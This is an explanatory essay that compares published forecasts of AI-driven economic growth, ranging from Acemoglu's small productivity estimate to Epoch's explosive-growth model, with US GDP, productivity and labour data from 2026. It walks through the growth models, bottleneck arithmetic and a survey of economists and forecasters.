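# Forecasts of sudden AI-driven economic change and ordinary macroeconomic data

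## What is being forecast, and what do the statistics show?

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists and AI researchers have published many forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. A survey of these forecasts, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), found that they range from about 0.1 to about 30 percentage points of extra growth a year over a decade. Few people would notice growth at the low end, but growth at the high end would make a country more than ten times richer within ten years.

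Recent US economic data look ordinary. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output grew by about 2.4 percent and output per hour by 2.1 percent, and the unemployment rate in November was 4.0 percent. An economist could mistake these figures for ones from the late 2010s. They count against a high forecast only if it implies something different for 2026, and often the forecasts imply nothing about that year.

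### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a given period. "Final" means that the flour a bakery buys does not count separately from the bread it sells. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which excludes the effect of rising prices. Gross domestic income measures the same total by adding up the wages, profits and other incomes that production generates. The two should be equal but differ a little because statisticians calculate them from different records.

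Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour or capital (machines, buildings, software and the like). The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital.

A small example connects them. Suppose an economy produces $10 million of goods and services in a year with 200,000 hours of work. Its GDP is $10 million and its labour productivity is $50 an hour. Workers receive $6 million and owners of capital $4 million, so the labour share is 60 percent and the capital share 40 percent. The next year, at unchanged prices, output is $10.3 million, hours are up 1 percent and the stock of capital is up 4 percent. GDP has grown by 3 percent and labour productivity by about 2 percent, to $51 an hour. To find the growth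 of TFP, economists multiply the growth of each input by its share of income and subtract the results from the growth of output:

3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4) = 0.8 percent

Giving workers more capital accounted for 1.2 points of the 2 percent gain in output per hour. The other 0.8 is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which nobody observes directly. It is whatever remains after capital is accounted for, so it includes better technology and organisation but also any errors in measuring output, hours and capital. The difference between labour productivity and TFP matters for AI because a country that buys many computers can raise its labour productivity for a while without any rise in TFP.

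The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bank lends at 5 percent and people expect prices to rise by 3 percent, the real rate is about 2 percent. Unlike the other measures, it depends on beliefs about the future, so it often comes up in arguments about whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

### What different growth rates amount to

Growth compounds, so small differences in an economy's growth rate lead to large differences in its size over time. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for ten years ends up (1 + *g*)¹⁰ times its original size.

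| Annual growth | Size after ten years (start = 100) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 122 | 35 |
| 4 percent | 148 | 18 |
| 10 percent | 259 | 7 |
| 30 percent | 1,379 | 2.6 |

The US economy's trend growth rate is roughly 2 percent a year. A decade of 4 percent growth would be very good for a rich country and would transform its public finances, but the economy would still be recognisable. Japan averaged close to 10 percent in the 1960s, as did China from about 1980 to 2010, but both were catching up with richer countries and could adopt methods that already existed elsewhere. An economy at the technological frontier cannot do that. No large economy has sustained 30 percent growth for a decade. Growth of about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the usual pace in rich countries, is called explosive growth.

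### The published estimates

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add a total of 0.71 percent to US productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated about half a point a year, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs 1.5 points, according to AI Frontiers. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated about 1 point.

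If GDP starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year without AI, it would reach about 122 after ten years. If each estimated gain from AI passed through fully to GDP, it would instead reach about 123 on Acemoglu's estimate, 128 on the OECD's and 141 on Goldman Sachs's. An extra 30 percentage points of growth a year would take it to about 1,600.

Only a few estimates lie near the top of the range. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) knew of just two concrete economic forecasts that allow for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do whatever people can do. In the forecast by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples over 15 years, an average of 7.6 percent a year; in the fastest of Korinek's scenarios, annual growth reaches 18 percent. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, world output rises tenfold by 2034, when the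 model reaches full automation. Counted from 2025, that is an average of 29 percent a year. Many more people have published dates for the arrival of advanced AI than estimates of its subsequent effect on output or wages, so the upper end of the range rests on much less work than its prominence would suggest.

The estimates are also harder to compare than a single range suggests. Acemoglu's figure is for US productivity, while Epoch's is for world output. To put them on one chart, AI Frontiers applied every growth rate to US GDP, took the middle of any range and assumed 2 percent growth without AI. The forecasters also asked different questions. Cunningham objects that Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, effectively assumes that AI will get no better than it already is. On that reading, the low estimates describe what existing AI would do once firms had put it to use. A reader could accept Acemoglu's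 arithmetic and still expect far more growth because they expect AI to improve. Part of the gap between the estimates is therefore a disagreement about the technology, and the rest is about how an economy responds to it.

### Two views, and the ground between them

Two groups of writers are usually taken to represent the opposing positions. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI systems can do AI research themselves. This is a form of the rapid-transformation view, that AI will raise economic growth far above its historical range within years or a couple of decades. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. They hold the gradual-change view, that AI will change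 the economy over decades, at the pace of earlier major technologies, with growth staying within its historical range. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think slow adoption will set the pace of change, whatever the systems can do in a laboratory.

Forecasters of gradual change and forecasters of sudden change agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, according to their joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect gradual change, accept in the essay that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. They expect plenty to remain for people to do, including controlling the AI systems, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50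 years.

The joint essay also states unusually clearly what would prove one side wrong. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people at virtually everything, and do it faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that if anyone develops and deploys such a system within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen concede that AI behaves broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI is near. Until then, when AI automates one task, people move to another, and some part of the work that AI cannot yet do remains a bottleneck.

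Because of that second concession, the two camps expect much the same from the next few years. Both thought it probable that early 2029 would still look basically like late 2025, with people doing most jobs. At a workshop in July 2025, some of the essay's authors spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The two camps would have forecast similar employment figures for 2026, even though they disagree sharply about the 2030s.

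Many economists belong to neither camp, and the two labels mark the ends of a range of opinion. Goldman Sachs's extra 1.5 percentage points of growth would nearly double the US trend rate, which is a large change but far from explosive. Korinek and Suh's tripling of GDP in 15 years means growth at nearly four times the US trend rate, but only about a quarter of the average pace in Epoch's model. Someone could also expect very capable AI soon but slow growth, for example because of regulation or a shortage of some input.

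### The US economy in late 2026

The United States has the richest data and much of the AI industry, so its figures get the most attention. On 25 November 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimated that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). Its first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4 percent. Gross domestic income grew at a similar rate, 4.4 percent.

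The annual rate of 4.3 percent for the third quarter of 2026 makes growth sound like more of a break with the past than it was, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) quotes quarterly growth as if the pace lasted a whole year. Output rose by 1.1 percent between the second quarter and the third. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists slower annual rates for the three previous quarters: 0.5 percent for the last quarter of 2025, then 2.5 and 2.2 percent. Together, the four quarters amount to growth of about 2.4 percent over the year. A similar spurt a year earlier did not last. In BEA's April 2026 estimates, growth was 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and almost zero in the fourth.

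Some of the latest strength comes from AI. BEA raised its estimate because consumer spending and business investment were higher than it first thought, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) links most of the investment to AI. Money that firms spend domestically on building AI adds to GDP immediately, whether or not the AI ever makes anyone more productive.

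Productivity is closer to what the forecasts are about. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Its earlier report, *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026), gave an increase of 2.2 percent for the year to the second quarter, when output grew 2.5 percent and hours 0.2 percent.

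Over the longer period since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, according to figures from the same agency in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This increase of 0.7 percentage points is more than the OECD expects from AI and about half of what Goldman Sachs expects. Crediting AI with all of it would be a mistake, because the period begins three years before the release of ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, which changed how and where people work and which businesses survived.

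The Tribune also reports that workers' share of the output of nonfarm businesses fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0 percent over the year, about half as fast as output per hour. Many economists would expect the labour share to fall if machines were replacing people on a large scale. But the US labour share has been drifting down since about 2000, so the new low in 2026 is as consistent with that trend as it is with machines replacing people.

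Labour market data show no sign of mass displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that unemployment was 4.1 percent in October and had stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent since March. It fell to 4.0 percent in November. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for work in the previous four weeks, so it can fall when people give up looking. This may have happened in November, when the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, but BLS considers a monthly change in payrolls statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so the fall is indistinguishable from no change. Hiring has picked up in 2026. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month through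 October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

### What such figures can do to a forecast

The same statistic may contradict one forecast, support another, and be no test of a third.

Growth of 2.4 percent contradicts a forecast of 10 percent for the United States in 2026, but not a forecast of 10 percent from 2035. Whether current data can contradict a forecast therefore depends on its onset date, the date at which growth first leaves its historical range, if it ever does. Most people who expect explosive growth make no claim about 2026, according to AI Frontiers. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen co-wrote with their opponents in November 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

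The low end of the range is just as hard to test with GDP. If Acemoglu is right, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. BEA revised its growth estimate for a single quarter by 0.9 points, so no one could tell from the headline numbers whether an effect that small was present.

An observation supports a forecast only if it is more likely when that forecast is true than when its rivals are. Low unemployment in 2026 fits the gradual change that Kapoor and Narayanan expect, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors would also expect it at this stage, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one view to the other.

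A fair objection to the rapid-transformation view is that no amount of ordinary data can refute a forecast whose date can be moved. The three *AI 2027* authors had already changed their dates by the time of the joint essay. When their scenario appeared seven months earlier, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. They attributed the change to events since then and to improvements in their model. Those are respectable reasons, but it is fair to ask how many such changes could be made before the view had to be given up. A forecast that specifies a path is easier to test. Epoch's tenfold rise in world output by 2034 requires average growth of 29 percent a year from 2025. If the world economy grows by an ordinary 3 percent a year until 2030, it will need to grow by about 71 percent a year over the remaining four years to reach that level.

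## How could growth jump, and what could hold it back?

Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year and Epoch AI's tenfold rise in world output come from different models of how an economy uses machines. Acemoglu adds up the savings from using AI for some of the tasks people do now. In models of explosive growth, machines can replace all workers, including those who design better machines. Other economists expect machines to take over most tasks, but think the tasks left to people will limit total output for a long time.

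### Adding up savings on tasks

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) bases its estimate on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how cost savings in one part of an economy add up. TFP rises by the share of GDP that comes from the tasks AI affects, multiplied by the average percentage by which AI lowers their cost. For example, if AI cuts costs by 20 percent on tasks that account for a tenth of GDP, TFP rises by 2 percent.

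He built both numbers from earlier research. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had rated which tasks language models could speed up, and these made up about 20 percent of the US economy. From a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, Acemoglu inferred that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. For the savings, he averaged two experiments with AI assistants, one in professional writing and one in customer support, and got a 27 percent cut in labour costs. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15.4 percent:

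0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071, or 0.71 percent over ten years

He reached this result in his April 2024 draft. He thought even that might be too high, because both experiments involved tasks that AI learns easily, so he lowered it to 0.55 percent to account for harder tasks, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). On either figure, the effect of AI in its first years would be too small to see in the productivity statistics.

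The labour share is the least outdated of his inputs. The others describe AI as it was around 2023. The 23 percent figure reflects the cost of building vision systems for particular workplaces, but firms can now rent general-purpose models. In both experiments, a person did the job with a chatbot's help, but newer systems can do much longer tasks alone. In slides from May 2026, the Stanford economist Charles Jones reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic.

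Newer inputs raise the answer, but only so far. Suppose firms used AI for all the tasks on Eloundou's list and saved half the labour cost. TFP would rise by about 5.7 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.55 points a year. That is eight times Acemoglu's estimate and close to the OECD's. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report. (Aghion and Bunel's higher figure of about 1 point comes from comparing AI with earlier technologies.)

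Acemoglu's sum can't produce explosive growth from any reasonable inputs, because it relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. It also leaves out any effect of AI on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the paper's biggest problem and argues that even a moderate shift towards computing in research could double productivity growth. Acemoglu's figure is still a reasonable estimate for early AI tools alone.

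### Machines in place of workers

If a firm today doubles its machines without hiring anyone, its output rises by much less than double, because it runs short of people to work with them. Growth in rich countries has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, at a rate of about 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, ask what happens when machines can do the workers' jobs as well. In the simplest case output is

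Y = AK + BL

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* the number of workers, and *A* and *B* the yearly output of each machine and each worker. Machines are themselves part of output. If the economy invests a fraction *i* of output in new machines and a fraction *d* of the old ones wear out each year, the stock changes by

dK/dt = iY − dK

Once machines produce nearly everything, output is about *AK* and grows at a rate of *iA* − *d*. Growth no longer depends on human labor, and wages as a share of income, *BL*/(*AK* + *BL*), fall towards zero.

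This economy's growth rate depends on *A*. Suppose it invests a fifth of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces half its own cost in a year, growth is 5 percent. If it produces its full cost, growth is 15 percent, and for 30 percent it must produce 1.75 times its cost. Explosive growth therefore requires both full automation and machines that are cheap relative to what they produce. If *A* keeps improving, the growth rate rises every year.

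Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to work out how cheap. In their model, which holds technology constant, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI system that does one worker's job costs less than

$150,000 × i^(10/7)

If a fifth of output is invested, explosive growth requires the computing that matches a human brain to cost no more than about $15,000. The estimated cost is also about $15,000, assuming that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If the figure is 10¹⁶, which is also plausible, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 computing prices. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years. But the estimate leaves out the cost of robots, which any physical job would need.

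A fixed supply of land and other natural resources would slow growth without necessarily stopping it. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth equals the growth of total factor productivity divided by the share of income that goes to whatever the economy cannot produce more of. Today that is mainly labour, which receives about two-thirds of income, but after full automation it would be land and other natural resources, which would receive perhaps 5 percent. If their share stayed at 5 percent, the same technological progress that now gives 2 percent growth would give about 27 percent. If the economy could not find substitutes for these resources, their share would rise and growth would eventually stall.

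What would the data show beforehand? Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy where a machine that can do any job exists but costs too much. Firms start to build it once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

where 1/θ is the cost of a machine that does one worker's job and α is capital's share of income. If α is one-third, the machine pays for itself once it costs less than twice the amount of capital per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker, so the threshold is roughly $850,000. While the price is above that, growth and the labour share stay as they were. After the price drops below it, growth starts from its old rate and climbs, and the labour share falls.

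Steady growth in this model is therefore weak evidence of how close the threshold is. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fast growth will probably come at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". Comparing the price of a machine that can do a whole job with the wage would be a better guide.

### Automated research

Research adds another feedback. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an automated economy with two equations. Writing *T* for the level of technology and *R* for the resources spent on research:

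Y = T × K^β

(dT/dt)/T ∝ T^(−φ) × R^λ

The exponent β measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows. λ measures how much faster discoveries come when research spending rises, and φ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if

λ/φ + β > 1

Suppose an economy doubles both its machines and its research spending. Technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' work on US research implies that λ/φ is about 0.32, so technology improves by a factor of 1.25. If β is 1, doubling the machines also doubles output, and the two changes together multiply it by 2.5. Because output more than doubles, it allows a still larger increase in investment next time. At β = 0.68, output exactly doubles and growth stays steady. In the present economy, capital's exponent is closer to one-third, so doubling machines and research multiplies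 output by only about 1.6, and growth slows unless the workforce grows too.

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that something like this feedback drove growth for most of the last 10,000 years. Extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This stopped when rich societies began to have fewer children, and growth at the frontier has been roughly constant since. On this account, AI would restore the feedback because an economy could again turn output into more workers. The early history is hard to measure, though, and some economists attribute growth more to institutions than to the number of people having ideas.

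Automating research without automating production may not be enough to make growth explosive. Trammell and Korinek find that growth could stay bounded if parts of the research process cannot be sped up. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), including Korinek, are more optimistic about feedback effects. They model several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up work in others, as when better software speeds up research on hardware and other technology. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

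A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output then heads toward infinity within six years. No real economy could do that, so the result is better read as growth too fast for the model's assumptions to hold. The six years start with software research already fully automated, which is the most disputed part of the scenario. Ordinary GDP figures five years after that point would therefore be very strong evidence against the simulation, but earlier ones would be no evidence against it.

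### Bottlenecks

Most work consists of several tasks, and doing one of them faster helps only until another task delays the rest. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals had stiffened in the cold, although almost everything else worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after those O-rings. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the same idea "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to compute.

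Economists measure how well one task can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If *s* is below 1, every task is essential, and an unlimited amount of one cannot make up for the lack of another. Suppose output depends on many equally important tasks, with workers spread evenly over them, and AI then does a fraction *f* of the tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts. Two things follow:

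- The automated tasks no longer hold anything up, which multiplies output by (1 − f)^(−s/(1−s)).
- The workers who did them move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people.

Multiplied together, these raise output by a factor of

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−s))

If *s* is 0.5 and AI takes over half the tasks, each effect doubles output, and the total is four times what it was. Other values give:

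| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| 50 percent | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 percent | 27 | 100 | about 2,150 |

Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. In the first decade, output rises by 23 percent, or about 2.1 percent a year. Growth averages 3.7 percent a year between 40 and 50 percent automation, and 15 percent a year between 80 and 90 percent. Growth accelerates even though the pace of automation is constant, because each percentage point is a larger share of the tasks people still do. It is a hundredth of their work at the start and a tenth once they do only a tenth of all tasks. GDP data would show several decades of fairly ordinary growth and then a jump.

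In the model, though, ordinary growth data can still be evidence against rapid automation. If machines took over 5 percent of tasks in a single year, output would rise by 11 percent, or by about 5 percent if none of the displaced workers had found new work yet. Growth of 2.4 percent is good evidence that US firms did not automate tasks that quickly in 2026, regardless of what AI was capable of doing.

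The jump also depends on generous assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu, who derive the same formula, warn that AI will not do an unlimited amount of any task. If AI added at most nine times the present input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even if every task were automated. They are also unsure what share of tasks would stay too expensive to automate.

Economists also disagree about *s*. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, while Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 for substitution between tasks. The two quantities differ somewhat, because firms can replace workers with machines within a task even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

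### How slow could an explosion be?

Jones and Tonetti start with an extreme example in which all software becomes free and unlimited. US GDP would rise by only about 2 percent, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by 18 percent. (The figure is 19 percent in Jones's later journal article, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).) These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If the people and equipment released from cognitive work could spread evenly over everything else, the gain would be about 78 percent by the same arithmetic. The actual gain would fall somewhere between 18 and 78 percent, depending on how many displaced workers could change occupations, for example from accountant to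 electrician or nurse.

The two economists then simulate an economy where automation also speeds up research. In their main case, machines keep improving relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In their fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Jones sums up the argument by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". His slides from May 2026 include an even faster case, with growth of 13 percent in 2040.

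Jones and Tonetti ran their main case with different assumptions about the distant future. Growth eventually sinks to a low rate if people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, but explodes if machines can take over everything. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so during that time we could not use GDP to tell which one the economy was on.

The fast case is easier to test, and so far its forecast has been too high. Its simulation begins with growth already at 4.2 percent, well above US growth over the past year. The same acceleration could still start later, but anyone who expects that would need to explain the delay.

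Both cases depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period since 1950. If its answers overstate the pace of automation by a factor of two, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their historical finding is also sensitive to such an error. They calculate that without any new automation after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later TFP growth. The paper is a draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

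Critics mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how long they last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. History gives Jones some support, since US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. But none of those technologies could do most of the tasks in an economy, so the record is a weaker guide to the effects of a technology that can.

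### Slow adoption

The *f* in the bottleneck formula counts tasks that firms have handed over to machines, which may be far fewer than the tasks machines can do. Kapoor and Narayanan think this gap will last for decades. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* account of their argument, a new method must first become a product, then people must choose to use it, and then organisations must change their procedures to suit it. Sometimes the law must change too. Developers also learn from each round of use what to fix in the next, so slow adoption slows the technology's development as well. Self-driving cars are the usual example. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 desert race that showed they could work.

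Safety is one cause of delay. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Another cause is the need to reorganise work. Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, where owners had to rearrange their buildings and their work before they got the full benefit of the new motors.

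Many people can use AI while little of their work changes. In an August 2024 survey, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The researchers who ran the survey estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan take the figures as a sign of slow adoption. The figures could equally count against Acemoglu's forecast, since the top of the productivity range exceeds the TFP gain he expected over ten years, though labour productivity and TFP are not quite the same. The survey is more than two years old, and both the systems and their use have changed a great deal since.

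People who expect faster change reply that AI differs from electric motors because a capable enough system could learn an existing job as a new employee does, so a firm would not have to reorganize first. New companies could also adopt AI from the start and take business from slower ones, as Uber did to taxi firms. Regulation could hold them back, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that it would do so for several decades when the gains from adopting AI anyway are so large. During the industrial revolution, England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. The bans may still have slowed the spread of the technology, and a delay of a few decades would be enough to make AI's effects gradual.

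Slow adoption alone would not keep growth ordinary. If AI could do 90 percent of tasks and firms took 50 years to hand them over, output would still rise a hundredfold with *s* at 0.5, an average of 9.6 percent a year. With *s* at 0.3, growth would average 6.8 percent. Growth would stay within its historical range only if people also kept a large part of the work, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. If people kept half of all tasks, output would rise fourfold over the 50 years with *s* at 0.5, or 2.8 percent a year.

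## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Economists who have forecast AI's effects mostly expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the US economy to grow at about its usual rate. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Its economic questions were about the United States.

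The economists are not a random sample of their profession. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3 percent finished. Only two of the 69 economists came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Senior and North American economists replied less often than others, so the researchers gave their answers more weight, which lowered the growth forecasts slightly. This weighting can't correct for any differences between economists who were willing to spend a working day on questions about AI and those who weren't.

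Each respondent divided 100 percent between three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI assists people. It reviews scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive anywhere a person can.
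- **Rapid:** AI outdoes people at most mental and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, does better than any freelance programmer or paralegal, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of people today. Whether anyone was using it made no difference.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public 18 percent. Respondents also forecast growth, first without assuming any particular scenario and then assuming each one in turn. The economists' median forecast was 2.5 percent a year for both 2025–29 and 2045–49. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for comparison lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent for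 the earlier period, so the economists were about half a point more optimistic than most of these forecasts.

If the rapid scenario came true, the median forecasts (in percent) were:

| Group | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3 | 3.5 | 59.1 | 55.0 |
| AI experts | 3.7 | 5.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 3.7 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 54.6 |
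| General public | 3.5 | 4.5 | 60.6 | 57.7 |

Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62 percent when the survey closed. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would cause about 10 million job losses, roughly half of the fall to 55 percent. Most of the rest would happen anyway, largely because the population is ageing.

The growth forecasts for 2025–29 are a poor guide to the effects of such advanced AI, because that period ends a year before the date the scenario describes. The forecasts for 2045–49 are a better guide. By then, AI that outdoes people at most tasks would have existed for about 15 years, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent, below the US average of about 4 percent between 1951 and 1973. In the bottleneck model, growth is 1.5 percentage points a year higher for 20 years if firms automate 14 percent of tasks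 in that time (with *s* at 0.5), or 19 percent (with *s* at 0.3). The forecast therefore makes sense only if people keep doing most of the work that AI could do, or if something else slows growth.

The economists mentioned both possibilities. Their most common reason was slow and uneven adoption, and many cited the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of energy and chips to offset the gains. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs. Karger and colleagues also suspect that people stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey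 displayed prominently beside each question.

### What a median leaves out

Someone who thinks growth will probably be ordinary but might be extraordinary cannot express that in a single median. Suppose a forecaster gives an 86 percent chance to growth of 2.3 percent and a 14 percent chance to growth of 15 percent. The median is 2.3 percent, because more than half of the probability is there. The mean is much higher:

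0.86 × 2.3 + 0.14 × 15 = 4.1 percent

If the forecaster raised the 15 to 30, the mean would go up to 6.2 percent and the median would stay at 2.3.

The survey's 2.5 percent is a median of medians. Each respondent gave a 50th percentile, the growth rate they thought the economy was as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The researchers then took the median of these answers across the group, weighting the responses in the economists' case. The result omits the tails of each person's forecast and is little affected by people with extreme forecasts. If 30 of the 64 economists who answered the growth question had expected 20 percent, the median could still have been 2.5 percent.

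We can check whether the economists had a large tail in mind, because they also forecast growth for each scenario. Weighting their median forecasts by the average probability of each scenario gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent

This matches their overall forecast. If they had expected 15 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the sum would have been 4.1. So the typical economist in the survey doesn't expect explosive growth even if AI advances quickly.

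The check is only approximate, because medians need not combine in this way as means do. The researchers also asked people to reconsider answers that contradicted each other, which makes a match more likely. The answers fit less well for labour productivity. The scenario forecasts average 2.4 percent a year, but the economists' overall forecast was 2.0, the same as their forecast for the slow scenario. Some may have answered the overall question without fully allowing for faster progress.

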